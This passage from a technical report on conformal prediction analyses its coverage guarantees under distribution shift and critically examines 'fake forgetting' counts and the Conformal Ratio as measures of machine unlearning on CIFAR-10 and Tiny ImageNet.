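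Both kinds of variation occur even when the data are exchangeable. Without exchangeability, coverage can fall far below the target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from another database, coverage for all five was between 20% and 25%. At least for logistic regression, the size of the sets did not show that anything was wrong, since every patient in the second group received a set with exactly one label.

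Sometimes the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. This is called covariate shift, and Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for it. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, which says how much more common input x is among the new examples than among the calibration examples. For a new input x, calibration example i gets the weight

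pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold is the lowest calibration score at which the cumulative weight, counted from the lowest score up, reaches 1 − α. If the cumulative weight never reaches 1 − α, the threshold is infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary procedure.

Suppose that four of the 19 calibration photographs were taken at night, with scores of 0.33, 0.64, 0.78 and 0.93, and that the ratio of night to daytime scenes is three times as high among the new photographs. Each night photograph then counts three times and each daytime one once. If the new photograph is also a night scene, the total is 15 + 12 + 3 = 30, and the running total has to reach 27. It does so only at the highest calibration score, so the threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.93.

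Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test examples. After the researchers changed the mix of inputs, it covered 82.2%, and weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between splits with weighting, because uneven weights reduce the calibration set's effective size. The usual rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective size of about 14 for the 19 weighted photographs.

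The ratio must be known or estimated well, and every kind of new input must have some chance of appearing in the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026) estimates the ratio by choosing weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the new ones. Very large ratios are also a problem. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 for one group and close to 1 for everyone else. Under a bound that scales with the largest ratio, 2,000 calibration examples would count as only about 95, so the paper develops sharper bounds for coverage with a single calibration set.

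Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach, which doesn't require knowing how the data have changed. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, giving more weight to those that seem most like the new one. The shortfall in coverage then satisfies

(1 − α) − P(true label in the set) ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

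Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the scores before and after swapping the new example with calibration example i. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero, so weighting does not lower the guaranteed coverage.

For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the test example. If that distance is 0.01 for every calibration example, a 95% target still gives at least 93% coverage. Coverage is also at most about 97% if there are no tied scores and the calibration set is large. The theorem alone does not determine whether coverage will be above or below the target.

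In a test on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 85.2% coverage against a target of 90%. Coverage rose to 89.0% when Barber and colleagues reduced the weights by 1% for each step back in time. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, so drift over time caused the loss of coverage.

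Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on new, unlabeled images using labels derived from the model's own predictions. On CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, this recovers some of the lost coverage but makes the sets larger. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) studies how far coverage can stray from the Beta distribution when the data shift or depend on one another. The half-point standard deviation for 2,000 examples therefore cannot be relied on when the data are not exchangeable.

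### Why the sets cover training examples too often

A training photograph and a calibration photograph may not be exchangeable once a model has trained on only one of them, even if both came from the same camera on the same day. Exchangeability requires that swapping the two photographs leave the distribution of their scores unchanged. Training tends to lower the nonconformity score of the photograph it uses, so swapping them before training would move the low score to the other photograph.

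Suppose that training on a photograph halves its score. If the model had trained on the 19 calibration photographs from the earlier example, their scores would run from 0.005 to 0.465. All of them would be below the original threshold of 0.78, which was set using unseen photographs, so coverage on these 19 would be 100% instead of the intended 90%.

Shi and colleagues' retrained model classified 99.69% of its training images correctly, but only about 92% of unseen images. Every non-empty prediction set includes the model's top label, so coverage of the training images must be at least 99.69% minus the percentage of sets that are empty. A threshold calibrated for 95% coverage on unseen images can therefore easily give more than 99% coverage on training images.

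Likelihood-ratio weights cannot extend the coverage guarantee to the forget set. If the forget set is a random part of the training data, its photographs come from the same source as the calibration photographs, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and the weighted threshold equals the ordinary one. The two sets differ in whether the model was trained on them, but the weights depend only on the inputs. The coverage-gap bound allows for differences in the scores, but if the model has memorised much of its training data, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

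The original model's coverage of the forget set should therefore be above 95%. For a model retrained without a randomly chosen forget set, the deleted photographs are like any other unseen photographs, so the guarantee applies to them. Neither argument applies to an approximately unlearned model, because it trained on the forget set and was then altered, often using the same photographs again. Its coverage of them could be 99%, 95% or 20%, since no theorem determines the value.

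Shi and colleagues concede in a footnote that exchangeability may not always hold in unlearning, and say they use conformal prediction directly as a way to evaluate unlearning. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the resulting coverage as guaranteed. Alkhatib and colleagues assume that, given the training set, the calibration data are exchangeable with the data on which they test unlearning. This assumption is hard to defend when the data used to test unlearning are part of the training set, which they describe as the typical case, though they also discuss a version of their method that does not need the assumption.

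### A 95% set is not a 95% probability for one photograph

A procedure with 95% coverage produces sets that contain the true label 95% of the time, over repeated draws of calibration and test examples. This does not mean that a particular photograph with the set {dog, cat} has a 95% chance of showing a dog or a cat. The photograph already has a label, and the set either contains it or doesn't. The same procedure can also produce an empty set, which has no chance of containing the true label. Ding and colleagues make a related point that coverage at a single input is hard to interpret when the input determines the label, as a picture of a dog does.

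We also cannot infer from the guarantee why a given label is in the set. Suppose a model gives a deleted photograph of a cat a probability of 0.15 for "cat", which is a score of 0.85. With the 19 calibration photographs, "cat" is in the set when alpha is 0.05 but not when alpha is 0.1, even though the model has not changed. The label might be in the set because the model memorised the photograph, because it learned to recognise cats from thousands of others, or because it is so poor that its sets contain almost every label.

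The presence of the true label in a prediction set is weak evidence that the model trained on the photograph. Suppose the sets contain the true label for 99.7% of the photographs that the model trained on and 95% of those it didn't, and that a given photograph is equally likely to be of either kind. If its set contains the true label, the probability that the model trained on it is 0.997/(0.997 + 0.95), or about 51%, compared with 50% before checking the set.

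A missing label is much more informative in this example, since it lowers the probability to 0.003/(0.003 + 0.05), or about 6%. However, this figure applies only to a model that nobody has tampered with. Random labelling trains the model to give wrong answers on the forget set, which can push the true label out of the prediction set. A missing label may then be a result of this further training on the photograph.

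## Counting forgotten images whose true label is still in the set

Unlearning accuracy counts a deleted photograph as forgotten whenever the model's top label is wrong, even if the true label came a close second. In *Redefining Machine Unlearning* (January 2025), Shi and Wang used prediction sets to find these near misses and concluded that unlearning methods often forget less than their unlearning accuracy suggests. Shi, Liu and Wang revised the paper in May 2025 and called the problem "fake unlearning". Their short version, *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Machine Unlearning* (2025), appeared at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The main conference accepted the final version in 2026, where Shi and colleagues renamed the problem "fake forgetting". The main counts are the same in every version.

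### The experiment

Shi and colleagues used their ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, with a random forget set of 5,000 images in one experiment and 25,000 in the other. They set a separate threshold for each unlearned or retrained model, using 2,000 calibration images. Alpha was 0.05 and the nonconformity score was one minus the label's probability.

They then counted the forget-set images that each model misclassified and checked how many of these were cases of fake forgetting, where the true label is still in the prediction set.

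| Method | Misclassified of 5,000 | True label still in the set | Misclassified of 25,000 | True label still in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 431 | 132 (30.6%) | 2,745 | 1,573 (57.3%) |
| Finetuning | 192 | 112 (58.3%) | 647 | 431 (66.6%) |
| Random labelling | 380 | 173 (45.5%) | 2,625 | 1,795 (68.4%) |

The six percentages average about 54%. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that conformal prediction can "recover" more than half of the images that unlearning accuracy counts as forgotten, and that the unlearning methods have not fully removed the traces of the forget set.

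"Recover" is a strong word here, because only someone who already knows the true label can check whether it is in the set. Anyone else would just see a set such as {dog, cat}. In these cases, the set always contains at least one wrong label, because it includes the model's top label, which is wrong.

A bigger problem is that two of the six percentages come from retrained models. These models never trained on the forget set, so they have no traces of it to remove. Yet the raw count of fake forgetting is higher for retraining than for finetuning, at 132 images against 112 in the smaller experiment and 1,573 against 431 in the larger one.

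### What to expect from a model that never saw the images

The retrained model's result follows from the coverage guarantee, which applies to a random forget set that the model never trained on. Its prediction sets should therefore contain the true label for about 95% of the forget set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) proves that if a model has truly unlearned a large random forget set, its accuracy on that set is very unlikely to differ much from its accuracy on a large test set. The paper concludes that maximising the error on a random forget set is not true unlearning.

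Let e be the share of forget-set images that the model misclassifies, and m the share whose true label is missing from the prediction set. A non-empty prediction set always contains the model's top label, so if it lacks the true label, the model misclassified the image.

This link could fail if a set were empty, but empty sets are very unlikely here. With the retrained model's threshold of 0.883, a label enters the set only if its probability is at least 0.117. The most probable of the ten labels always has a probability of at least 0.1, so a set is empty only if the model spreads its probability almost evenly over all ten.

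Nearly all the missing labels therefore belong to misclassified images. Among the misclassified images, a share m of the whole forget set has lost its true label and the remaining e − m has kept it, which gives

share of mistakes with the true label in the set ≈ (e − m)/e = 1 − m/e.

In the smaller experiment, the retrained model's sets left out the true label for 431 − 132 = 299 of the 5,000 images. That makes m 5.98%, and e is 8.62%, so the formula gives 1 − 5.98/8.62 = 30.6%. This must match the reported figure because it uses the same counts. A more useful check takes m from the guarantee, as 5%, instead of measuring it from the sets for the forget set. The formula then predicts 42% for the smaller experiment and 54% for the larger one, compared with the 30.6% and 57.3% that Shi and colleagues found.

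The first prediction is 11 points too high, but chance can explain the gap. With 2,000 calibration images and 5,000 forget-set images, the measured miscoverage has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Dividing by the error rate of 8.62% gives a standard deviation of nearly 7 points in the share. The retrained model's coverage of the test images was also slightly low, at 94.4%, which suggests that this threshold was a little too strict for unseen images in general.

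The formula also works for a network that nobody had tried to make forget anything. The ImageNet study by Angelopoulos and colleagues used an alpha of 0.1, and its ResNet-152 had an error rate of 21.7%. For these values, the formula predicts a share of 54%, close to the actual 52%.

### The share depends on accuracy and on alpha

For a model with no memory of the forget set, the amount of fake forgetting depends on how often the model is wrong and on the alpha the user picked. Both retrained models had completely forgotten their forget sets, but the one trained on fewer images made more mistakes, and its share of fake forgetting was almost twice as high.

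The share of mistakes that are fake forgetting would be much lower for a more accurate retrained model. For the one trained by Jia and colleagues, which has an error rate of 5.41%, the formula predicts a share of only about 8% at an alpha of 0.05. The share is higher on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the retrained model of Shi and colleagues misclassified 14.7% of the forget set, and its prediction sets contained the true label for 94.4% of the forget set. This implies that about 62% of its mistakes were fake forgetting.

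Raising alpha can remove fake forgetting. When alpha is 0.1, the threshold of the retrained CIFAR-10 model in the smaller experiment falls to 0.192, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.808 to enter the set. The true label of a misclassified image can never have a probability above 0.5, because some other label has at least as much. The count therefore drops from 132 to zero for the same model and images. The finetuned model's threshold falls to 0.079, so its count also drops to zero. In the first version of their paper, Shi and Wang recommended an alpha of 0.1 and used it for most of their analysis, but they used 0.05 for these counts.

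### The authors' replies

Shi and colleagues think retraining worked. They take the 132 images as evidence that unlearning accuracy, which counts wrong top labels, is a poor measure of forgetting, and they are right that it treats near misses and confident mistakes alike. But the same images are also evidence against using the prediction set as a replacement. A model that has never seen an image can still include the true label in its set, so finding the label in another model's set does not show that the other model remembers the image.

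They concede in a footnote that exchangeability may fail in unlearning. This concern applies only to methods that start from a model trained on the forget set, so it does not affect the argument about retraining.

The footnote also describes the goal of unlearning as making the forget set behave like the calibration data. The threshold is chosen so that the prediction sets contain the true label for about 95% of the calibration images. A method that fully achieved this goal would therefore keep the true label in the set for about 95% of the forget images, including some that the model misclassifies. In the 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues also plot the nonconformity scores of the forget set against those of the calibration set and treat a close match as a sign of success. That comparison fits their stated goal much better than the count does, because it doesn't treat the presence of the true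 label as a failure.

The count would make more sense if the aim were to stop the model from giving certain labels at all. Alkhatib and colleagues have this kind of aim, since they want the prediction sets to leave out the true labels of the forgotten data. They call it "fake conformal unlearning" when a method lowers the model's performance on those data but the sets still contain the true labels.

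The count can still mislead when the sets are large. Shi and colleagues also retrained a model without any images of one CIFAR-10 class. It misclassified every image of that class, as it should. The threshold for the deleted class was 1.000, which admits every label, so each set contained all ten. All these images therefore meet the definition of fake forgetting, although a set with all ten labels gives no information about the image. Shi and colleagues go on to propose the Conformal Ratio, which divides coverage by average set size, so larger sets lower the score.

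### Why gradient ascent looks good

Shi and colleagues mark a lower share of fake forgetting as better in their table of counts, though they do not use this share as their final score. By this measure alone, gradient ascent would rank first in the smaller experiment. It misclassified 30 of the 5,000 images, and only two of those 30 (6.7%) kept their true label in the set. The share for retraining, the reference for successful unlearning, is 30.6%.

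Gradient ascent does well here because the share excludes the 4,970 images that the model still classifies correctly. Shi and colleagues ran the method for only one pass over the data to avoid damaging the model, and that pass seems to have removed very little. Of all 5,000 images, about 4,972 have their true label in the set after gradient ascent, compared with about 4,701 after retraining.

The true label is rarely in the prediction set for the few images the model still misclassifies, because the threshold is strict. The model classifies 94.1% of the test images correctly, so very few sets need a second label to reach 95% coverage. The threshold is 0.621, so a label must have a probability of at least 0.379 to be included. The true label of a misclassified image is included only if its probability is between 0.379 and 0.5.

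Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the model's weights, is at the other extreme. It appears in the 2025 workshop paper by Shi and colleagues but not in the 2026 version. It left the model with a test accuracy of only 41.1%. The model misclassified 2,995 of the 5,000 forget-set images, and 2,751 of these (91.9%) still had their true label in the prediction set, because a model this inaccurate needs very large sets. The share alone would therefore rank Fisher forgetting as the method that forgot the least, although it damaged the model more than any other.

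### Comparing the forget set with test images

Test images are a fairer comparison, since none of the models trained on them. If prediction sets contain the true label more often for misclassified forget images than for misclassified test images, the model may still be responding differently to the forget set than to unseen data. Shi and colleagues do not report this share for test images, but it can be estimated as 1 − m/e from each model's test accuracy and test coverage.

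| Method | Mistakes on the forget set | True label in the set | Share | Estimated share for test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 431 | 132 | 31% | 31% |
| NegGrad+ | 435 | 115 | 26% | 33% |
| Random labelling | 380 | 173 | 46% | 46% |
| Finetuning | 192 | 112 | 58% | 42% |
| Salun | 185 | 117 | 63% | 39% |
| Gradient ascent | 30 | 2 | 7% | 7% |
| SSD | 25 | 2 | 8% | 5% |

The estimates are rough because they rest on averages over three runs, and an error of half a point in coverage would move them by 5 to 9 points.

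The two shares agree for retraining, as they should. They also agree for random labelling, so its 173 cases of fake forgetting are about what we would expect from mistakes on unseen images. For finetuning and Salun, the shares are 16 and 24 points higher on the forget set. This gives some support to the original suspicion, since these two methods may have pushed the true label out of first place while leaving it close behind. The size of the gap for finetuning is uncertain, because its counts imply coverage of at most 98.4%, while another table in the paper gives 99.4%. The higher figure would raise finetuning's share to about 84%.

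But unlearning accuracy had already shown that both methods failed, since each misclassified less than half as many forget-set images as the retrained model did. The comparison with test images doesn't reveal the failure of gradient ascent, because the method's share is 7% on both sets. Its error rates do reveal it, at 0.6% on the forget set and 5.9% on the test images. A measure computed only on misclassified images will not detect the failure of a model that still classifies nearly every image correctly.

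### The same count for a membership attack

Shi and colleagues repeated the count with their membership inference attack. The attack is a classifier with two labels, "member" and "non-member", so conformal prediction can also turn its output into a set. They took the forget-set images that the attack classified as non-members, the sign of successful forgetting, and counted how many still had "member" in their prediction sets.

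In the smaller experiment, the attack called 654 images non-members of the retrained model's training data, but 209 of these (32.0%) still had "member" in their prediction sets. The same was true of 216 of 400 images (54.0%) for finetuning and 1,011 of 1,289 (78.4%) for random labelling. When half the data was forgotten, the shares were 32.3%, 46.0% and 85.4%, in the same order. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that fake forgetting affects membership attacks too.

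With the retrained model, however, "non-member" is the correct answer for all 5,000 images. For 209 of them, the attack predicted "non-member" but not confidently enough to exclude "member", so the set contains both labels. Counting these sets as failures of forgetting gives the wrong label more weight than the correct one.

The attack uses the model's confidence, and it predicted "non-member" for almost twice as many images after random labelling as after retraining. This is probably because training on random labels gave the model unusually low confidence on the forget set. That low confidence is a trace of the unlearning procedure, and counting how many sets still contain "member" would not reveal it.

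### The heat maps

Shi and colleagues also offer visual evidence from Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that contribute most to a classifier's score for a label. They show maps for two deleted photographs, one of a wok and one of swimming trunks. Both come from Tiny ImageNet, although the 2025 versions caption them as CIFAR-10, which has neither class.

The original model classifies both photographs correctly. After finetuning, the model gets both wrong, but their true labels are still in the prediction sets and the maps still highlight the object. The last pair of maps comes from a model trained with a new loss that Shi and colleagues designed to push the true label out of the set. This model's prediction sets exclude the true labels, and the highlighted areas have moved away from the object. In the 2025 versions, Shi and colleagues write that this "confirms" that forgetting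 is better when the set excludes the true label.

Two photographs are too few to confirm a general claim, and the figure has no maps from a retrained model. A model that had learned what woks look like from other photographs would probably highlight the wok in this one too, even if it had never trained on it. The maps can therefore show that the finetuned model still responds to the object, but not whether that response comes from training on this photograph or on other photographs of woks. If a retrained model also highlights the wok, a map that has moved away from it suggests that the new loss changed the model more than retraining would have.

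## Scoring unlearning methods by coverage and set size

The share of fake forgetting leaves out every image that the model still classifies correctly, and it rises when the prediction sets are large. Shi and colleagues therefore score forgetting with a different number, the Conformal Ratio, which uses every image in the forget set and takes the size of the sets into account:

Conformal Ratio = coverage / average set size.

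Coverage and average set size are averages over the same images, so the number of images cancels when coverage is divided by set size. The ratio is therefore the number of sets that contain the true label divided by the total number of labels in all the sets, which is the share of listed labels that are correct. Suppose three deleted pictures of cats get the sets {cat}, {dog, cat} and {truck, ship}. These sets list five labels, two of them correct, so the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. A set can contain only one true label, so the ratio can never exceed 1.

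A model that remembers the forget set usually gives each image a prediction set containing only the true label, so the ratio is close to 1. If the model's predictions carry no information about the true labels, the true label is no more likely to be in a prediction set than any other label. The ratio is then one divided by the number of labels, or 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. It falls below this value only if the model leaves out the true label more often than the wrong ones.

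Very different models can have the same ratio of coverage to average set size. If a model's sets contain the true label 95% of the time and average 1.9 labels, the ratio is 0.95/1.9 = 0.50. A model that always gives exactly one label and is right half the time has the same ratio, 0.50/1.0 = 0.50.

Shi and colleagues interpret the ratio according to the purpose of the unlearning. For privacy, the best method is the one whose ratio is closest to the retrained model's. For removing biases or incorrect information, they no longer use the retrained model as the standard, and a better method has a lower ratio on the forget set and a high ratio on test images.

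### Twelve methods on CIFAR-10

Shi and colleagues compared retraining with 11 other methods for forgetting a random tenth of the training data, with alpha set to 0.05. Four of these methods have not yet been described in this report. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a corrupted model on the forget set. LoTUS makes the model's outputs on the forget set less certain. SFRon adjusts its updates to protect what the model learned from the retain set. MUNBa treats forgetting and preservation as two players who bargain over each update.

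Some of the published figures cannot be right. On CIFAR-10, MUNBa is reported to cover 5% of the forget set while classifying 99.4% of it correctly, with about one label per set on average. On Tiny ImageNet, NegGrad+ has a ratio of 1.052, and the figures for MUNBa and Salun are also inconsistent. These are the main results for CIFAR-10, excluding those entries.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Coverage of the forget set | Average set size | Ratio on the forget set | Ratio on test images |
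|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8.6% | 94.1% | 1.089 | 0.864 | 0.879 |
| NegGrad+ | 8.7% | 93.4% | 1.068 | 0.875 | 0.873 |
| Random labelling | 7.6% | 97.0% | 1.242 | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| SFRon | 4.8% | 97.7% | 1.100 | 0.889 | 0.834 |
| Finetuning | 3.8% | 99.4% | 1.008 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| Salun | 3.7% | 98.7% | 1.132 | 0.872 | 0.832 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 99.4% | 1.002 | 0.994 | 0.936 |

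The ratio corrects one fault of the share of fake forgetting, which made gradient ascent look like the best method. The ratio includes the thousands of images that the model still recognises after gradient ascent, so gradient ascent scores 0.994, far from the retrained model's 0.864.

Under the privacy reading, the methods rank differently by unlearning accuracy than by the ratio. NegGrad+ is closest to retraining in unlearning accuracy, followed by random labelling, SFRon, finetuning and Salun. Salun ranks first by the ratio, followed by NegGrad+, SFRon and random labelling. Shi and colleagues conclude that Salun handles fake forgetting well and that random labelling does not.

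The table doesn't support this conclusion. Salun covers 98.7% of the forget set, while random labelling covers 97.0%, which is closer to the retrained model's 94.1%. Salun's sets are also larger than the retrained model's. It ranks first only because these two differences cancel when coverage is divided by set size, which gives almost the right answer, 0.872. Salun is also far from the retrained model on two other measures. It misclassifies less than half as many forget-set images, and the membership inference attack labels 57.6% of the forget set as members, compared with 86.9% for retraining.

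The ranking is also less certain than it looks. Random labelling's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.089 over three runs, which is larger than its distance from retraining (0.076). Salun and NegGrad+ are 0.008 and 0.011 from retraining, and the difference between them is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

Random labelling has the lowest, and therefore best, ratio of coverage to set size on the forget set at 0.788, followed by retraining, Salun and NegGrad+. Ranking by unlearning accuracy would instead give the order NegGrad+, retraining, random labelling and SFRon. But random labelling has nearly the same ratio on test images, 0.796. Its prediction sets are larger for images in general, so most of its low score comes from a less certain model rather than anything specific to the forget set.

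Fisher forgetting, which ruined the model, has the lowest ratio on the forget set, at 0.122, close to the floor of 0.1. Shi and Wang describe this as the highest forgetting quality but note that the model's predictions are the worst. This ratio is little evidence of forgetting, because the ratio on test images is almost as low, at 0.128.

The forget set is random, so a model that has forgotten it should have about the same ratio on the forget set as on new images. The two ratios differ by 0.015 for retraining and by less than 0.01 for NegGrad+ and random labelling. The ratio on the forget set is higher by 0.055 to 0.059 for finetuning, SFRon and gradient ascent, and by 0.040 for Salun, so these four models are still more certain about the deleted images than about new ones. This check doesn't require a retrained model, and by this measure Salun is among the methods that forgot too little.

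### Larger sets on Tiny ImageNet

The second benchmark used Tiny ImageNet and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Tiny ImageNet has 200 possible labels, so set size varies much more and can largely determine the ratio.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Coverage of the forget set | Average set size | Ratio on the forget set | Ratio on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
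| Retraining | 14.7% | 94.4% | 1.876 | 0.503 | 0.516 |
| Finetuning | 6.9% | 99.4% | 2.133 | 0.466 | 0.389 |
| SFRon | 9.3% | 98.9% | 2.000 | 0.495 | 0.429 |
| Bad Teacher | 17.3% | 97.7% | 5.473 | 0.179 | 0.188 |
| Random labelling | 26.9% | 96.9% | 17.890 | 0.054 | 0.111 |

Random labelling has by far the lowest ratio because its sets average 17.9 labels. The sets still contain the true label for 96.9% of the deleted images, more often than after retraining. The low ratio is a good result if the aim is to keep the model from singling out the right answer, but the method almost completely fails to exclude the true label.

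It has also failed if the aim is privacy. Its sets average 8.6 labels on test images and about twice that on the deleted images, so the model is less certain about the deleted images than about others it never saw. A retrained model's sets are nearly the same size for both groups, averaging 1.88 and 1.84 labels. Anyone who compares set sizes could therefore suspect that these images were chosen for deletion.

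Finetuning shows that slightly worse performance on all images can hide a model's memory of deleted ones. On CIFAR-10, the finetuned model's ratio was well above the retrained model's, as expected from a method that forgets too little. On Tiny ImageNet, the finetuned model covers 99.4% of the forget set and misclassifies less than half as much of it as the retrained model does, but its ratio is lower, at 0.466 against 0.503, which alone would imply that finetuning forgot more than retraining did. The ratio fell because finetuning made the model somewhat worse on all images, which enlarged the sets and lowered the ratios on both the forget set and the test images. The ratio on the forget set is still 0.077 higher than on test images, which shows that the model remembers the deleted images.

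Bad Teacher comes closest to retraining in unlearning accuracy but is far from it in the ratio. Shi and Wang take this as evidence that the ratio detects true labels that unlearning accuracy misses. A simpler explanation is that Bad Teacher damaged the model, whose test accuracy is 79.0%, compared with 86.0% for the retrained model. Its ratios on the forget set and on test images are also almost equal.

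### A different alpha can reverse the ranking

Raising alpha raises the ratio, even when the model and the images stay the same. For the model retrained on CIFAR-10, the ratio is 0.864 when alpha is 0.05, 0.943 at 0.10, 0.975 at 0.15 and 0.988 at 0.20.

At an alpha of 0.20, the threshold is 0.003, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.997 to enter a set. No set can have more than one label, so the average size of 0.789 means 21% of the sets are empty. The model misclassifies only 8.6% of the forget set, so more than half of the empty sets belong to images it classifies correctly. Empty sets add nothing to the numerator or denominator of the ratio, which therefore measures the model's accuracy on the images about which it is almost certain. That accuracy is close to 1 for nearly every method, and finetuning's distance from retraining shrinks from 0.122 to 0.012.

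Choosing 0.05 instead of 0.10, both common values, reverses the ranking. At 0.10, random labelling is closest to retraining, with a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for NegGrad+ and SFRon and 0.036 for Salun. At 0.05, Salun is first and random labelling is fourth. In the first version of the paper, Shi and Wang used 0.10 and wrote that random labelling outperforms NegGrad+ once the ratio accounts for true labels left in the sets. In the 2026 version, Shi and colleagues used 0.05 and gave the same reason for finding that random labelling performs poorly. Both versions use the same underlying measurements.

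Shi and colleagues recommend a small alpha because large values produce empty sets. This is a good reason to avoid 0.20, and to a lesser extent 0.10, since the retrained model's sets already average fewer than one label there. But this doesn't make 0.05 correct, because the same alpha can suit one model in a comparison but not another.

### Other nonconformity scores

Shi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with three other ways of building the sets. The method of Sadinle and colleagues also uses one minus the label's probability. EntmaxScore derives its score from an alternative to the usual formula for turning a network's outputs into probabilities. The third is the adaptive score of Romano and colleagues.

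| Method | Main experiment | Sadinle and colleagues | EntmaxScore | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.863 | 0.805 |
| Finetuning | 0.986 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.808 |
| Random labelling | 0.788 | 0.676 | 0.883 | 0.573 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.860 |
| Salun | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.407 |

With the adaptive score, Salun drops from 0.872 to 0.407 and becomes the method furthest from retraining. Finetuning is now the closest, at 0.808 against retraining's 0.805, even though it clearly forgot too little. Shi and colleagues respond that the adaptive score is unsuitable for judging unlearning because it produces loose sets and depends on the noisy order of improbable labels. This weakness is known, but it is not clear that it explains such a large change with only ten labels. Training on random labels may have spread Salun's remaining probability over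 many labels. The adaptive score would reflect this, while a score of one minus the label's probability might not.

The paper describes the other two conformal methods as giving results similar to the main experiment. That is true of retraining, NegGrad+ and Salun, but random labelling is the furthest of all the unlearning methods from retraining with the sets of Sadinle and colleagues, and the third closest with EntmaxScore. Finetuning's ratio falls from 0.986 to 0.901 between the first two columns, which use the same nonconformity score. Separate thresholds for each class or a different training run might account for this, but the paper doesn't explain it.

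### Calibrating on altered images

Random labelling and Salun train the model on wrong labels for the forget set, which gives those images unusual nonconformity scores. Shi and colleagues regard this as a distribution shift and propose correcting it by treating the calibration images the same way. Their "shadow model" trains first on the training data and the correctly labelled calibration images, then on the calibration images with random labels. A "semi-shadow model" needs less training because it starts from the original model and does only the second step. On Tiny ImageNet, five rounds of the second step were enough to align the calibration scores with those of the forget set.

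This correction roughly restores exchangeability between the calibration images and the forget set, but it removes much of the information an evaluator wants. If the two groups of scores match perfectly, coverage of the forget set will be about 95% by construction. The original mismatch was evidence that the unlearned model treats the deleted images differently from unseen ones, which a retrained model would not do. At least for the privacy reading, ordinary unseen images are the better calibration set.

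### Hard images, whole classes and subclasses

The retrained model's ratio, which is the target under the privacy reading, can be anywhere from the floor to 1, depending on the deleted images. Shi and colleagues tested a forget set of CIFAR-10 images chosen to make unlearning as difficult as possible. The retrained model classified all of them correctly without having trained on them, and each of its prediction sets contained only the true label, so its ratio was 1.000.

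Finetuning, SSD, NegGrad+, MUNBa and SFRon matched this perfectly. The original model would presumably match it too, so a perfect score here isn't evidence of unlearning. Under the other reading, the best method would be SCRUB, with a ratio of 0.102, but SCRUB had practically destroyed the model, whose test accuracy was 15.7%.

When the forget set is a whole class, the target is a low ratio instead of a high one. The retrained CIFAR-10 model puts all ten labels in every set for the deleted class, so its ratio is 0.100. On Tiny ImageNet the sets contain all 200 labels and the ratio is 0.005. Shi and colleagues regard retraining and random labelling as truly effective here because unlearning accuracy is 100% and the ratio approaches zero, though on CIFAR-10 it approaches 0.1, the value for a model with no knowledge of the class.

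In these experiments the deleted class has its own threshold. Its coverage is therefore high almost regardless of how much the model has forgotten, and nearly all the information about forgetting comes from the set size. The retrained CIFAR-10 model's threshold for the other classes is 0.982. Applying that threshold to the deleted class would probably exclude most of its true labels, and the ratio of coverage to set size would fall towards zero instead of stopping at 0.1.

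The ratio does detect clear failures. On CIFAR-10, the model unlearned with SSD still recognised almost the whole deleted class, with an unlearning accuracy of 1.2%, and had a ratio of 0.966. On Tiny ImageNet, the finetuned model misclassified only 13.8% of the deleted class, and its ratio of 0.119 was more than 20 times the retrained model's.

The ratio does not reveal some other failures. After LoTUS, the Tiny ImageNet model still classified 91% of the deleted class correctly, but its sets averaged 199 labels and its ratio was 0.005, the same as for retraining. Raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the average set to 1.3 labels and raised the ratio to 0.750. The likely cause is that Tiny ImageNet supplied only 50 calibration images per class. By the standard formula, the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 scores when alpha is 0.05 and the fifth-highest when it is 0.10. At 0.05,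 if the model is badly wrong about two of the 50 images, the threshold is close to 1 and almost every label enters every set, even for images that the model recognises easily.

The same thing happened when Shi and colleagues deleted one subclass from CIFAR-20, a version of CIFAR-100 that groups its 100 image classes into 20. The retrained model misclassified 97.6% of the deleted images, its sets contained all 20 labels, and its ratio of coverage to set size was 0.050. LoTUS misclassified only 7.4% of them, but its sets averaged 19.97 labels and its ratio was also 0.050, so the ratio alone did not distinguish it from retraining.

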